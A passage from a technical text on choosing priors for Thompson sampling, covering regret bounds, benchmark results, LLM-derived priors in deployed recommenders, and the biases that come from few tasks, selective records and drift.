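regret ≤ regret of exact Thompson sampling with prior Π + 2B·Σ (T − t + 1)·ε_t, summed over the rounds.

Here ε_t is the largest total variation distance between the algorithm's distribution over arms in round t and that of exact Thompson sampling, and 2B bounds the expected difference between two arms' mean rewards. The factor T − t + 1 counts the rounds that a different choice in round t can affect. If ε_t equals ε in every round, the second part is B·T(T+1)·ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and T = 10,000, this exceeds T unless ε is below 0.0002.

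Both parts are averages over problems drawn from Π, so the bound covers errors in approximating the posterior but not errors in the prior. If the real problems come from a different distribution P, the regret can be higher by up to T times the distance between P and Π, as with any other misspecified prior.

In Tan and colleagues' benchmarks, which averaged five runs of 10,000 rounds on each problem, the algorithm with the broad prior had the lowest regret on all six nonlinear synthetic problems. On one of them, its regret was 233, compared with 15,691 for Thompson sampling with a linear model. On a linear problem, its regret was 261, compared with 67 for the linear model. A broad prior thus does somewhat worse than a narrow one when the narrow one is right, but it avoids very large losses when the narrow one is wrong.

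*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests networks on populations that differ from the training prior. The networks solve search tasks, so the results concern accuracy rather than regret. In one task, the network must locate a hidden point with 20 coordinates. Each query returns, with some errors, whether the point lies above or below the query in each coordinate. The networks were trained on uniformly distributed points and found about 90 per cent of such points to within the required distance. The researchers then drew points from non-uniform Beta distributions without retraining the networks.

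One variant trains a separate component to choose the queries. Its accuracy rose to 0.943 when the points were concentrated near the centre, but fell to 0.612 under Beta(0.5, 7), which puts most coordinates near one edge. Two variants that draw queries from the network's current estimate of the point's location, much like Thompson sampling, stayed above 0.83 throughout. Both shifts are large in total variation distance, so the distance alone doesn't predict the harm. The shift towards the edge did harm because it made the points harder to locate and the query component had little training on such cases.

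### Priors in deployed systems

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes its algorithm as a generalisation of Thompson sampling for contextual bandits. Twice a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a participant a message. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), a pilot with 10 participants in spring 2023 preceded the main trial, in which 70 people took part for 70 days each. About five people joined every two weeks, and the algorithm updated weekly on everyone's data, so later participants benefited from what it had learned from earlier ones.

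The designers also had data from an earlier study, which tracked the brushing of 32 people over 28 days. But as *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) stresses, the participants in that study received no messages. The designers could use the data to estimate how much people brush without a message and how much they differ from each other, but not how a message affects brushing. In bandit terms, one of the two arms had never been played, so the designers had to base their beliefs about that arm on other information.

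Language models can also supply priors for untried arms. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a live test at the comics platform NAVER WEBTOON, which shows readers' comments to users to interest them in a comic. GPT-4.1 estimated each comment's click rate from its text. The system turned each estimate into a Beta prior equivalent to about 40 imaginary impressions, while a control group used a uniform prior.

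The language-model priors helped most when feedback was sparse, with the largest gains after a comment had collected a little. The effects varied considerably between age and gender groups. This is evidence that such priors can help, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the text. The uniform prior has an average click rate of 50 per cent and carries as much weight as two impressions, whereas the model's estimates for typical comments were between 10 and 30 per cent. A prior with a realistic average and the same strength for every comment might have produced part of the gain.

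The platform's prior also has a lasting influence, because the system uses only the last seven days of clicks. In the platform's logs, the median comment had 12 impressions in that time, which leaves the prior with about 77 per cent of the weight. This share doesn't shrink in later weeks unless the comment's traffic grows, so an error in the language model's estimate would persist.

*Structure, Not Belief* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model when the learner picks several arms at once and sees each one's reward. Using the model's information to choose which arms' random draws to correlate helped in runs of moderate length, but using information of the same quality as beliefs about the arms did not. The experiment with real model output covered one data set and one language model. The paper also notes that fixed correlations change how the learner explores even if the wrong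 arms are grouped together, so a fair comparison needs a similar sampler that doesn't use a language model.

Past data can also make performance more reliable. *ParetoBandit* (2026) sends each request to one of several language models and starts with priors from past data. These priors lowered early regret. A few runs without them had more than twice the median regret, but no run with them did. Long-run performance was the same with or without the priors. The gains depend on the past data at least favoring the better models.

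### Few tasks, selective records and drift

A prior estimated from a small number of tasks can be dangerous even if the learner knows each task's μ exactly. If 10 per cent of drugs are good, a record of 20 drugs contains no good one with probability 0.12. A company that uses the share of good drugs in its record as its prior then gives the good instance a weight of zero, which no later success can correct. Adding one imaginary good drug and one imaginary bad drug to the record gives a weight of 1/22, or 0.045, which is still too low but can rise with later successes.

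Records can also mislead because of how earlier learners chose their arms. Suppose the company used the five-play trial on all its past drugs, with 100 patients available for each. Good drugs usually passed and went to all 100 patients, while most bad ones were dropped after five. The success rate over all patients who received a new drug is then about 64 per cent, although the average drug has a success rate of 36 per cent. Using the known means of 0.9 and 0.3 for good and bad drugs, the company would conclude that 56 per cent of its drugs are good. If it counts only the first five patients for each drug, its estimate is right on average, which is why Simchowitz and colleagues fix the opening plays in advance. Meta-Thompson sampling avoids the bias by computing the probability of each task's complete history, and the rule that chose the arms cancels out, as it does in a single task.

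A population of tasks gives the learner more chances to collect the data it needs to correct its prior. With a weight of 0.001 on "good" and 100 rounds per task, Thompson sampling tries arm 2 in about one task in ten. Over 1,000 tasks, this gives first results for about 95 drugs. A learner that updates its prior between tasks can use these results to raise the weight, whereas one that restarts with the same prior repeats the mistake in every task.

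The two-level model also assumes that P stays the same. If laboratory screening raises the share of good drugs from 10 to 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, the company's record mixes two populations. With 200 drugs from before the change and 50 from after it, the whole record would give an estimate of about 14 per cent. An estimate from the latest 50 drugs is right on average, but its standard error is 6.5 percentage points even if the company knows exactly which drugs are good. Using a shorter record therefore lets the prior adapt faster but makes it noisier. A change this large would be easy to notice, because the old prior predicts about 5 good drugs among the latest 50 and the company would find about 15.
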